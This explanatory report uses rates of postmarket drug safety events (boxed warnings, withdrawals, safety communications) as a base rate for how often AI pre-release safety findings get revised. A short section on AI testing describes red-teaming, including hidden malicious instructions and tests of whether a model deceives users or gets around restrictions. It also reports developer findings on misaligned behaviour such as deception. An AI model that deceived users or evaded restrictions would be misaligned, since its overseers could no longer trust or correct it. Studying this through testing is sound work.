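# Drug safety problems found after approval as a base rate for AI safety testing before release

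## What is being compared, and what is a base rate?

Developers of large AI models test them before release. This testing, called pre-deployment evaluation, examines what a model can do and how it behaves, and developers act on its conclusions. A safety finding is a specific conclusion of this kind, for example that a model isn't skilled enough to help someone design a new biological weapon. After release, many people use the model, and the developer sometimes has to revise a finding because of new evidence. How likely is a revision, and how soon should we expect one?

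AI models have too short a history to give a good estimate of how often safety problems emerge after pre-release testing, but medicines have a much longer one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for decades approved drugs on evidence that its own staff describe as incomplete, and researchers have counted how many of those drugs later turned out to have safety problems. Drug regulation is already a familiar model in AI policy. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability from an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended considering the FDA's mix of premarket review and post-market reporting, at least for high-risk AI. That proposal was about institutions, whereas using the rate of safety problems in approved drugs as an estimate for AI depends on the idea of a base rate.

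### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a group of past cases, called the reference class. It is used as the starting estimate for a new case. Suppose a commuter wants to know whether tonight's train will be late. She took 500 trains last year and 50 ran late, so her starting estimate is 10%. But tonight is a Friday, and 15 of the 50 trains she took on Friday evenings ran late, which gives 30%. It is also snowing, and her train was late on three of the four snowy Fridays she can remember, which gives 75%.

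Tonight's train belongs to all three classes, and all three rates are valid. The snowy Fridays are most like tonight, but four trains are very few to base an estimate on. To choose a class, she has to weigh resemblance against the number of cases, which takes judgement as well as arithmetic.

In drug development, too, the base rate depends on which class a drug is placed in. Companies test drugs on people in three successive phases, and FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, reports that about 70% of drugs move on after Phase 1, 33% after Phase 2 and 25–30% after Phase 3. A drug now in Phase 3 belongs to the class of drugs that entered Phase 3, of which 25–30% get through. It also belongs to the class that entered Phase 2, of which about 8–10% get through both remaining phases (0.33 × 0.25 to 0.33 × 0.30), and to the class that entered Phase 1, of which 6–7% get through all three. The Phase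 1 figure is consistent with FDA's statement that, historically, more than 90% of drugs that clear animal studies are never approved.

For the drug in Phase 3, 25–30% is the rate to start from, because the lower rates include failures at stages the drug has already passed. The choice is harder for a safety finding about an AI model. It could be grouped with the same developer's earlier findings, with other developers' findings about the same danger, or, more loosely, with all expert judgements that a new product is safe enough to sell. Approved drugs fall in that last group, and they are appealing as a comparison because there are many of them and people have watched them for a long time.

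### How a US drug reaches the market

A drug company, which the FDA calls the sponsor, begins with laboratory work and usually animal studies that look for toxic effects. Congress passed a law in December 2022 confirming that companies may use methods other than animal testing to support a request to begin human trials, according to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives*. The FDA has since committed to moving away from animal testing as the default. After this early testing, the sponsor sends the agency its toxicity data, manufacturing details and trial plans. Reviewers have 30 days to let the trials go ahead or impose a hold, though holds are rare.

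Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people for several months to learn how the body handles the drug, what dose it tolerates and which side effects appear quickly. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred people who have the disease and lasts several months to two years. It yields more safety data and helps researchers plan the next trials, but it is too small to establish whether the drug works. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. It is meant to show a benefit, and it also supplies most of the safety data.

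In February 2026, two FDA leaders made a single adequate trial the default for drug approval, in place of the two large controlled trials that the agency's patient guide describes as the requirement for an application (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The sponsor must also provide confirmatory evidence, such as data from a related disease, similar drugs or animal models. Former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

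The drug company runs the trials at every stage. It "compiles the resulting data and analysis", according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, and submits them in a new drug application. The FDA offers advice during the process, but the company can ignore it.

The agency's work is mostly checking. It has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. According to FDA's *Step 4*, the next part of the patient guide, the review team has 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete application. Physicians and statisticians review the clinical data, pharmacologists review the animal data, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. Sometimes the agency also asks a committee of outside experts, whose advice it does not have to follow. The team then makes a recommendation,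 and a senior FDA official decides. If the drug can't be approved yet, the agency sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can run more studies, fix its factory or give up.

FDA uses the word "safe" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. In its account of the review process, the agency explains that a drug is "safe" if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. Reviewers can therefore approve a drug without ruling out worse risks, so a later warning doesn't by itself prove that they made a mistake. For some serious illnesses, FDA also grants accelerated approval based on a substitute measure that is likely to predict benefit, such as a drop in the level of a virus, on condition that the company goes on to confirm the benefit.

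An approved drug comes with a label, which here means the full prescribing information rather than the sticker on the bottle. The company and the agency work it out together. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006) describes it as a text for health care practitioners, containing what they need to use the drug safely and effectively.

The FDA monitors drugs after approval because "it is impossible to have complete information about the safety of a drug" when the agency approves it, according to its *Step 5*. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions, and clinicians and patients can also report them, according to Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness*. Manufacturers have 15 days to report, according to AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*, a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. The agency also searches insurance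 claims and electronic health records for signs of harm. A company generally needs the FDA's permission to change an approved drug's formulation, dosage strength or label, so the product on sale stays close to the one tested in trials.

### What happens when a new risk appears

The mildest formal response is a label change. The federal labelling rule, *21 CFR § 201.57* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), requires a company to add a warning about a significant hazard as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, even if this has not yet been proven. Prescribers may learn from the new label to order a blood test, lower the dose or avoid a certain combination of drugs. A change can also add a contraindication, a situation in which nobody should use the drug because the risk clearly exceeds any possible benefit.

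A boxed warning, also called a black box warning, is the most prominent warning on a US drug label and is printed inside a border. The FDA reserves it for risks of death or serious injury. It ordinarily has to be supported by clinical data, but serious harm in animals can be enough when there are no clinical data. The drug stays on sale, and doctors may still prescribe it. In September 2026, for instance, the FDA added a boxed warning about low phosphate levels to Injectafer, an injectable iron product.

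That example comes from the list in FDA's *Drug Safety Communications*. A safety communication is a public notice to patients and clinicians about a new safety issue. FDA may use one to announce a label change or only to report that it is investigating. The notice itself does not change what anyone may sell or prescribe.

A safety withdrawal removes a drug from the market because of harm, either by order or by the maker's decision. Patients who take the drug have to stop or switch. A withdrawal can happen quickly. On January 14, 2020, the FDA warned that a trial had shown a possible increased risk of cancer with the weight-loss drug Belviq, and on February 13 it asked the maker to withdraw it. In 2022, the approval of the lymphoma drug Ukoniq ended about four months after the notice of an investigation. Withdrawals differ from recalls, which are far more common (AI Now Institute cites as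 many as a thousand prescription drugs a year) and often involve a faulty batch rather than a problem with the drug itself.

The FDA also relaxes or removes warnings. In August 2020 it removed the boxed warning about amputations from the diabetes drug canagliflozin. In January 2026 it asked makers of GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss, to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from their labels.

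Researchers who study drug safety often group the more serious actions taken after approval as "postmarket safety events." These are safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications, but not ordinary label changes. The grouping affects the base rate because a count of withdrawals alone is much lower than a count that includes every public notice, and because one hazard can produce several successive events, as it did with Belviq.

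### How a developer tests an AI model

AI has no single required procedure, but the large developers do broadly similar things. A recent example with the usual contents is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the US developer published on September 1, 2026. A system card is a developer's public report on a model and its test results, and this one runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users.

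Some of the tests measure capability, such as whether the model can find and exploit flaws in software or help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Testers may run these on a version without safeguards to learn what the underlying model can do. Other tests try to provoke bad behaviour. Testers send harmful requests, hide malicious instructions in material that the model will read, or put it in situations where it could deceive its user or get around a restriction. Deliberate attack of this kind is called red-teaming. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar mix of tests at another leading developer, along with a newer method. Staff replay past conversations with the new model in place of the old one and count how often it misbehaves, which gives them a forecast of how often it will do so after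 release. Once the model is released, they can check the forecast by taking the same measurement on real traffic.

Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house. It also brought in outside evaluators, including METR, an organisation that assesses advanced models, and it considers their input when judging risk and making launch decisions.

The resulting findings vary in certainty. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it fell short of the next threshold, where a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. The company held that view "with some uncertainty". It called its result on the model's ability to run influence campaigns inconclusive. Other findings are comparisons. At the launch of the earlier Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour,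 such as deception, was low and similar to that of a previous model. The September card also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. New evidence had therefore changed a published safety judgement, although no product was withdrawn and no warning was shown to users.

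The developer usually decides whether to release a model. In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the same party sets the standard and decides whether models meet it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials completed the framework in August but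 had not published it by September 10.

Government testers' reporting lines and access to models have been changing. Staff at the US government's AI safety centre, now named CAISSI and formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In Britain, the AI Security Institute examines models before release when developers share them. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American companies not to share their models with the institute and then reversed itself.

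A developer that discovers a problem after release can tighten the safeguards, restrict access, roll the model or update back to an earlier version, or release a successor. Anthropic released its next pair of models on November 9, ten weeks after the September card (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They had their own system card, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), reviews its results on much the same topics, from biological threats to METR's outside report.

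| | New drug in the United States | AI model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The company | The developer, with some outside evaluators |
| What the tests involve | Animal or substitute studies, then trials on people over several years | Capability tests, red-teaming, simulated or replayed use |
| Who checks the results | FDA reviewers and site inspectors | Evaluators whom the developer invites; government testers, by voluntary access |
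| Who decides on release | A senior FDA official | Usually the developer |
| Standard | Benefits appear to outweigh known risks | Mostly thresholds and risk judgements of the developer's own |
| Public record | FDA-approved label | System card |
| Responses to a new risk | Label change, safety communication, boxed warning, withdrawal | Revised finding, tighter safeguards, restricted access, rollback |

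Drug approvals and system cards also differ in what counts as one case. The FDA approves a drug once for a given use, and a researcher can then track whether that drug has a postmarket safety event. A system card reports dozens of findings about a single model, and any one of them can turn out to be wrong while the rest hold up. To apply a rate per drug to AI testing, a researcher must first choose whether to count models or findings.

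## How often and how soon do approved drugs receive serious new warnings or leave the market?

Each newly approved drug counts as one case, but it is harder to choose which events to count and how long to watch for them. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of harm, while about a third have some postmarket safety event within roughly ten years. Both figures come from careful counts, but quoting either one without naming the event can badly mislead readers.

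### Boxed warnings and withdrawals, 1975 to 2000

Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, began with the 548 drugs containing a new active ingredient that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a compendium of drug labels, by hand for boxed warnings added after a drug first appeared there, and took withdrawals from official lists. They left out over-the-counter drugs, diagnostic agents and biologics (medicines derived from living organisms, such as vaccines). They also excluded boxed warnings that only told doctors to leave a drug to qualified specialists, since these may not point to any new harm.

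Of the 548 drugs, 45 gained at least one new boxed warning and 16 left the market for safety reasons. Five did both, so 56 drugs (10.2%) had at least one of these changes. Some drugs had several, and Lasser and colleagues counted 81 changes in all, most often for harm to the heart and circulation (17), the liver (15) or the blood (13). Half of the withdrawals came within two years of the drug's introduction, and half of all the changes came within seven years.

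A boxed warning records a decision about a label, which can come long after somebody notices the harm. Suddenly stopping a beta-blocker, a common type of heart drug, can make coronary artery disease worse. Timolol gained a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987, but three other beta-blockers had no such warning. In a count like this one, a single hazard appears as three events on three dates, with no event for the other three drugs.

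### Why 10% becomes 20%

Lasser and colleagues also estimated that a new drug has a 20% chance of gaining a boxed warning or leaving the market over 25 years. This is about twice the share of drugs for which they observed either outcome, but both numbers are correct.

The observed share of 10.2% treats all drugs alike, however long they have been on sale. By 2000, a drug approved in 1976 had had more than two decades to acquire a warning, while a drug approved in 1999 had had a year at most. If the newer drug had no event by then, it was counted as a drug without an event, although it could still have one later. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that observation stopped before any event happened. Survival analysis estimates the time to an event when some cases are censored. Here, a drug "survives" for as long as it has no event.

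Take five imaginary drugs that researchers follow until the same closing date.

| Drug | Years on sale at the closing date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | No event |
| B | 10 | Boxed warning after 3 years |
| C | 5 | No event |
| D | 12 | Boxed warning after 8 years |
| E | 20 | No event |

Two of the five drugs had an event, so the observed share is 40%. To calculate a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a researcher goes through the events in order of the drug's age and counts how many drugs were still under observation at that age without an event. At three years there were four (B, C, D and E), because drug A had been on sale for only two years. One of the four received a warning, leaving three quarters without one. At eight years only D and E were left, and one of them received a warning, leaving half without one. The estimated chance of getting past eight years without an event is therefore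 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, or 37.5%. The estimated chance of an event by then is 62.5%, well above the observed 40%.

Lasser and colleagues applied the same calculation to 548 drugs, which raised their estimate of the share that receive a serious new warning or are withdrawn from 10.2% to 20%. Their estimate for withdrawals alone rose less, from 2.9% to 4%. The smaller rise makes sense if withdrawals tend to come early, because most of the drugs had already passed the age at which withdrawal was most likely.

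The correction assumes that drugs with a short record will fare as older drugs did at the same age. That may not hold if the FDA becomes stricter or companies start to develop different kinds of medicine. The estimate is also least reliable for the longest times on the market, because few drugs have been followed that long. In the example, the drop at eight years rests on two drugs, and if D had not received a warning, the estimate would have been 25% instead of 62.5%. Lasser and colleagues had many more drugs, but only those from the mid-1970s had been on sale for close to 25 years.

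### A wider count, 2001 to 2010

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) studied the next decade of approvals, following all 222 new products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (183 conventional drugs and 39 biologics) until the end of February 2017. They counted more kinds of event, adding the FDA's safety communications to withdrawals and new boxed warnings. katheride reprinted their abstract in *Hot Topics*, a college library's series on new research.

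Downing and colleagues found 123 events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. These affected 71 products, or 32.0%. Using survival analysis, they estimated that 30.8% of products were affected within ten years, with a 95% interval from 25.1% to 37.5%. This estimate is slightly below the observed share because they followed half of their products for more than 11.7 years, so the 32.0% includes some events from after the tenth year. In the older study, the estimate was above the observed share.

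The safety communications explain only part of the difference from the earlier 10.2%, because boxed warnings were also more common. According to Patient Care Online, a news site for doctors, the 61 boxed warnings fell on 43 products, or 19% of the cohort. In the study by Lasser and colleagues, 8.2% of drugs gained a boxed warning. Part of the gap may come from biologics, which the older study left out, and part from a change in how readily the FDA issued such warnings. We can't tell from the totals how much, if anything, each contributed.

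Some of the events also came from the same discovery. In 2005 the FDA put a boxed warning on antipsychotics as a class, which counted as an event for both ziprasidone and aripiprazole. In 2006 it issued a safety communication about the triptans, a class that includes almotriptan, frovatriptan and eletriptan. Because products share hazards, the 222 products provide less information than 222 independent trials would, and the true uncertainty around the 30.8% is probably wider than the stated interval.

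Safety communications didn't reliably precede boxed warnings, either. Only eight of the 61 boxed warnings followed an earlier communication about the same product, and the communication had described the risk that led to the boxed warning in only four of those cases.

### Which drugs had more events?

Downing and colleagues then looked for characteristics known at approval that were associated with more events later. They report each result as a rate ratio, adjusted for the other characteristics. A ratio of 2 means that products with the characteristic had twice as many events per year on the market as products without it.

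| Characteristic at approval | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| For a psychiatric disease | 3.78 | 1.77–8.06 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15–4.21 |
| Biologic | 1.93 | 1.06–3.52 |
| Approval close to the regulatory deadline | 1.90 | 1.19–3.05 |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24–0.87 |

The intervals are wide because the groups are small. Only 28 products had accelerated approval, according to Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017), and Downing and colleagues advised readers to interpret the findings cautiously. Class-wide warnings may partly explain the psychiatric result, since one decision about antipsychotics produces events for several products.

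The last row shows that the 54 products the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others. This is surprising, because the results for accelerated approval and for decisions near the deadline seem to fit the idea that hasty decisions cause trouble later. However, accelerated approval concerns the kind of evidence the FDA will accept, not how long the agency takes to review it. A short review may simply mean that the application raised few questions.

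### Approvals after 2010

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent general count. It covers the same three kinds of event among all 560 new products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019, with follow-up to the end of 2024. These products include those from the decade that Downing and colleagues studied, plus nine years of later approvals.

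The FDA had taken at least one safety action on 130 of the 560 products (23.2%). AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that 1.4% of products had a safety withdrawal, 14.5% a boxed warning and 13.8% a safety communication.

The share fell from about a third to less than a quarter when newer drugs were included. Shorter follow-up is very unlikely to explain the drop, since the median was 12.1 years, slightly longer than in the earlier study. The newer products seem to have had fewer early events. Doernberg and colleagues split the group at March 2008, when a law giving the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs after approval took effect. Among products approved before that date, 20.7% had an event within five years, compared with 14.4% of those approved later. The rate ratio is 0.69, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.02, so chance could still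 account for the difference. For a drug approved today, though, I would treat "about a third" as towards the high end for these three events, and a quarter as a reasonable alternative.

Among 260 products approved after October 2013 in the new study, conventional small-molecule drugs had their first safety action in about a quarter of the time that biologics did. Downing and colleagues had found more events among biologics, so this result casts doubt on that predictor. Products whose review took more than 400 days also had their first action sooner, which agrees with the earlier finding of a low rate after short reviews. Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other products to have a first action. Doernberg and colleagues point out that problems are hard to detect when few patients use a drug, so the longer time may partly reflect small numbers of users.

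### Withdrawals on their own

*How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) counted only drugs that left the market. Of the 528 new drugs it identified that Canada's regulator approved from 1990 to 2009, 22 had left the market by October 2013, or 4.2% (interval 2.5% to 5.9%). Comparable figures were 2.9% in the older US cohort and 5.5% (16 of 289) for drugs that the European regulator approved from 1999 to 2009.

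Withdrawals can be hard to classify. Lexchin attributes 19 of the 22 to safety, and counting only those gives a rate of 3.6%. Two more drugs left because their benefits no longer justified their harms, and the last left over vaguely described concerns about how its trials had been run. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs that disappeared from the US market between 1955 and 2026, of which the FDA banned 78 and the makers discontinued 88. Some makers acted because of harm, as with the painkiller pirprofen, which damaged the liver. Others had commercial reasons, and the maker of the anaesthetic thiopental stopped selling it because prisons were using it in executions. Often the company gave no exact reason. Counting only FDA bans therefore misses some dangerous drugs, but counting every disappearance includes many harmless ones.

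The Canadian data also show how easily unequal follow-up can distort a comparison. Lexchin divided the drugs into four five-year groups by approval date and found that between 3.9% and 4.4% of each group had been withdrawn. One possible explanation, Lexchin suggests, is that neither testing before approval nor monitoring afterwards had become more rigorous. But drugs in the oldest group had at least 18 years in which they could be withdrawn, while those in the newest had between about four and nine.

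Lexchin's list of dates allows a fairer comparison, because every drug in the study had at least 1,370 days between its approval and the closing date. Counting only withdrawals within 1,370 days of approval gives 1 of 129 drugs (0.8%) for 1990–1994, 6 of 166 (3.6%) for 1995–1999, 1 of 119 (0.8%) for 2000–2004 and 4 of 114 (3.5%) for 2005–2009. With so few withdrawals, these differences may well be due to chance, but the steady 4% found when all withdrawals are counted is poor evidence that nothing changed.

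### Milder events and narrower groups

Most new safety information leads to something less serious than a boxed warning. Pinnow, Amr and colleagues (2018), in *Postmarket Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entity (NME) Drugs*, counted withdrawals and any change to a safety-related part of the label. Of 278 drugs that the FDA approved from 2002 to 2014, 195 (70.1%) had at least one such change during up to 13 years of follow-up. The earliest came 160 days after approval, and changes were most frequent from the second year to the eighth.

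An older government audit fell between these extremes. *FDA Drug Review* (1990), by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, covered drugs approved from 1976 to 1985 and counted new risks that could lead to a hospital stay, lasting disability or death. It found such risks for 102 of the 198 drugs with usable records, or 51.5%. Six of the 102 had left the market. The health department objected to the method and worried that the report would frighten patients away from useful medicines. GAO replied that the other 96 were still on sale, which meant that the FDA judged their benefits to outweigh even the new risks.

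*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) shows most clearly how much the rate depends on the definition, because it applies several definitions to the same 214 drugs for rare diseases, followed for a median of 6.7 years. Safety-related label changes affected 69.2% of them. A stricter category of withdrawals, suspensions and boxed-warning changes affected 14.5%, but most of those drugs already had a boxed warning, which the FDA and the maker strengthened. Only eight drugs (3.7%) gained their first boxed warning. None left the market permanently, though the leukaemia drug Iclusig was off sale for two months because of blood clots.

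Cancer drugs show a similar gap between mild and severe events. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents After Their Initial FDA Approval* (Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 drugs that target particular molecules involved in cancer, each on the market for at least ten years. All but two gained at least one new entry in the "warnings and precautions" section of the label, and the average number of entries per drug rose from 5.1 at approval to 8.5 ten years later.

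They report that 14 of the 37 drugs (37.8%) gained at least one boxed warning, but in their breakdown the number of boxed warnings rose for only ten drugs, fell for four and stayed the same for 23. The 14 therefore seems to include every drug whose number changed in either direction. The share with an increase is 27%, and with only 37 drugs, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 43%. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower share with new boxed warnings, 11.5%, among 52 cancer drugs, which is also a small group.

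In the 37-drug study, only two drugs gained a boxed warning five or more years after approval, but 30 gained an ordinary serious warning that late, including nine after more than ten years. The most serious problems in this group were mostly found early, while less serious ones were still being found years later.

### Why the median time to an event misleads

Downing and colleagues report a median of 4.2 years from approval to the first event, but only among the 71 products that had one. The other 151 had none, so the figure doesn't show how long a typical new drug goes before its first serious safety notice. The median for the whole group would be the time by which half of all products had had an event, and at ten years only 30.8% had.

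This kind of median also grows with the length of the study. In the five-drug example, the events came at three and eight years, for a median of 5.5 years. If the researchers returned ten years later and found that drug C had gained a boxed warning 14 years after its approval, the median would rise to eight years, although nothing about B or D had changed.

The Canadian withdrawals show the same pattern. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 1,271 days, about three and a half years, but individual times ranged from 231 days for the antipsychotic remoxipride to 7,750 days, more than 21 years, for a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin. If Lexchin had counted only withdrawals within five years of approval, the total would have been 14 instead of 22 and the median about 945 days, which would have made the problems look rarer and quicker to appear.

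Among products with an event in the first five years, Doernberg and colleagues report a median time to the event of 3.1 years for the older products in their study and 1.8 years for the newer ones. These medians cannot exceed five years, so comparing the 1.8 years with the earlier figure of 4.2 is not a fair way to judge whether the FDA now finds problems faster. Comparing 3.1 with 1.8 is fairer because both use the same five-year window. That comparison suggests that early actions now come sooner, although it rests on 91 of the 560 products.

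The share of drugs affected within a fixed time after approval, such as 30.8% within ten years, is calculated from all the drugs, including unaffected ones, and does not rise just because a study runs longer. Unlike the median time among affected drugs, it can also serve as a starting estimate for a new case.

The base rate for an AI model also depends on which event is counted. Replacing a released model because of harm is most like a safety withdrawal, which happens to about 4% of drugs. A developer's public notice of a serious new problem is closer to the events that affect a quarter to a third of drugs. A small correction to one finding among dozens in a system card resembles an ordinary label change, which about 70% of drugs undergo at least once.

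| Cohort | Event counted | Follow-up | Share affected | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexchin: 528 drugs, Canada, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal | 3 to 23 years | 4.2% | Median 3.5 years among those withdrawn |
| Lasser and colleagues: 548 drugs, 1975–1999 | Safety withdrawal | Up to 25 years | 2.9% observed; 4% estimated over 25 years | Half within 2 years |
| Lasser and colleagues: same drugs | New boxed warning or safety withdrawal | Up to 25 years | 10.2% observed; 20% estimated over 25 years | Half of all changes within 7 years |
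| Doernberg and colleagues: 560 products, 2001–2019 | Safety withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | Median 12.1 years | 23.2% | Within 5 years: 20.7% of older products, 14.4% of newer ones |
| Downing and colleagues: 222 products, 2001–2010 | Safety withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | Median 11.7 years | 32.0% observed; 30.8% estimated at 10 years | Median 4.2 years among those affected |
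| Stefanovski and colleagues: 37 targeted cancer drugs, 1997–2013 | New boxed warning | At least 10 years | 37.8% as reported; 27% with an increase | Two drugs after year 5 |
| GAO: 198 drugs, 1976–1985 | Serious new risk on the label, or withdrawal | Up to about 13 years | 51.5% | Not reported |
| Pinnow and colleagues: 278 drugs, 2002–2014 | Any safety-related label change, or withdrawal | Up to 13 years | 70.1% | Busiest in years 2 to 8 |

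## Do faster approvals lead to more safety warnings later?

A base rate taken from all approved drugs mixes quick approvals with slow ones. If quickly approved drugs have more safety problems, that rate is too low for a product released quickly, as an AI model may be when its developer releases a successor within ten weeks. An approval may be quick because the FDA spends less time on the same evidence, rushes the last few weeks to meet a deadline, or accepts less evidence to begin with, and these don't seem equally risky.

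### The 1992 law

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and many people thought it took too long. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge drug companies fees and use them to hire more reviewers. By 2014, industry fees covered more than 60% of the agency's spending on drug review (Wolfe, 2014, *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA’s drug approval*).

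In return, the FDA had to meet deadlines. It had 12 months to review a standard application, cut to 10 after 1997, and six months to review a priority one (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2012). Priority drugs promise a significant improvement or treat a condition with no satisfactory therapy. The agency had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff. The average approval time fell from 34 months to 16, according to *Safety Concerns About New Drugs Revealed* (2014), a press release from the consumer group Public Citizen.

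The law sped up reviews of nearly all new drugs from a known date, so researchers can compare drugs from before it with drugs from after it. Drugs that the FDA picks for faster review may differ from the rest in ways that affect their safety, and this comparison largely avoids that problem. But anything else that changed around the same time will also show up as a difference between the two groups.

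### Before and after the law

Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues made this comparison in *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), using 748 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 2009. The senior author, Lasser, had led the earlier count of 548 drugs. The Hospitalist reported that 114 of the 748 drugs (15.2%) gained a boxed warning and 32 (4.3%) left the market for safety reasons.

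Drugs approved after the law had 26.7 of these events per 100 drugs, about a quarter more than the 21.2 per 100 for drugs approved before it. Both rates are higher than the raw share of drugs with either event, which was at most 19.5%, presumably because Frank and colleagues corrected for drugs that had spent only a short time on the market, as Lasser's team had done.

The comparison covers up to 16 years of follow-up, about the longest possible for the first drugs approved under the law. Using the same limit for both groups avoids unequal follow-up, but it misses safety problems found later. Half of all boxed warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, and one drug was withdrawn for safety reasons 30 years after its release. Public Citizen estimated that a newer drug had a one in three chance of receiving a boxed warning or being withdrawn for safety reasons within 25 years,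 compared with 20% in the earlier study.

Frank and colleagues said they could not establish that the law caused the increase. A drug approved in 1980 spent its first 16 years mostly under the FDA of the 1980s, while one approved in 1993 spent them under the FDA of the late 1990s and 2000s. If the agency became more willing to issue boxed warnings over that time, the newer drugs would have received more of them even if they were no more dangerous. Companies may also have begun to develop riskier kinds of medicine.

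Drugs approved in a single year, 1997, also account for a quarter of all the safety withdrawals among drugs approved over 35 years. The FDA approved 39 new drugs that year, and eight of them later left the market for safety reasons. Three of the eight were fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics.

Wolfe, a co-author of the study and the founder of Public Citizen's health research group, suspects that haste was partly to blame. He points out that reviews of drugs that were eventually withdrawn took about three years before the law and one year after it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviews became shorter for all drugs, including those that stayed on sale.

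He also cites a 1998 survey that he and a colleague carried out, which 53 FDA medical reviewers answered. Nineteen named a total of 27 recently approved drugs that they had reviewed and thought the agency should have rejected. Twelve named 25 drugs that they thought it had approved too fast. The reviewers who answered may have been unhappier than those who didn't, but they had seen the applications.

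*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006), an earlier study, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings before and after the law. One of its authors, Clark Nardinelli, was an FDA economist. The study covered drugs that companies submitted between May 1981 and February 2006, when no drug approved under the law had been on sale for much more than 13 years. Half of the boxed warnings in the larger study took 12 years or more to appear, so the earlier study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter.

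### Approvals just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) avoided the before-and-after problem by comparing drugs approved under the same law. If deadlines make reviewers rush, drugs approved just before a deadline should later have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. In their original figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem (a boxed warning or a withdrawal), compared with 3% of the others.

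The FDA objected at once. It could not reproduce the numbers, and FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many.

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of 88 drugs approved shortly before deadlines had a severe problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missing warnings make a large difference. The correction reduced the rate for near-deadline drugs from nearly 5 times the rate for the others to 3 times. By a standard calculation, the remaining gap of ten percentage points has a 95% interval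 from about 2 to 18. The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently, since 88 of 314 drugs is 28%, far from a vast majority.

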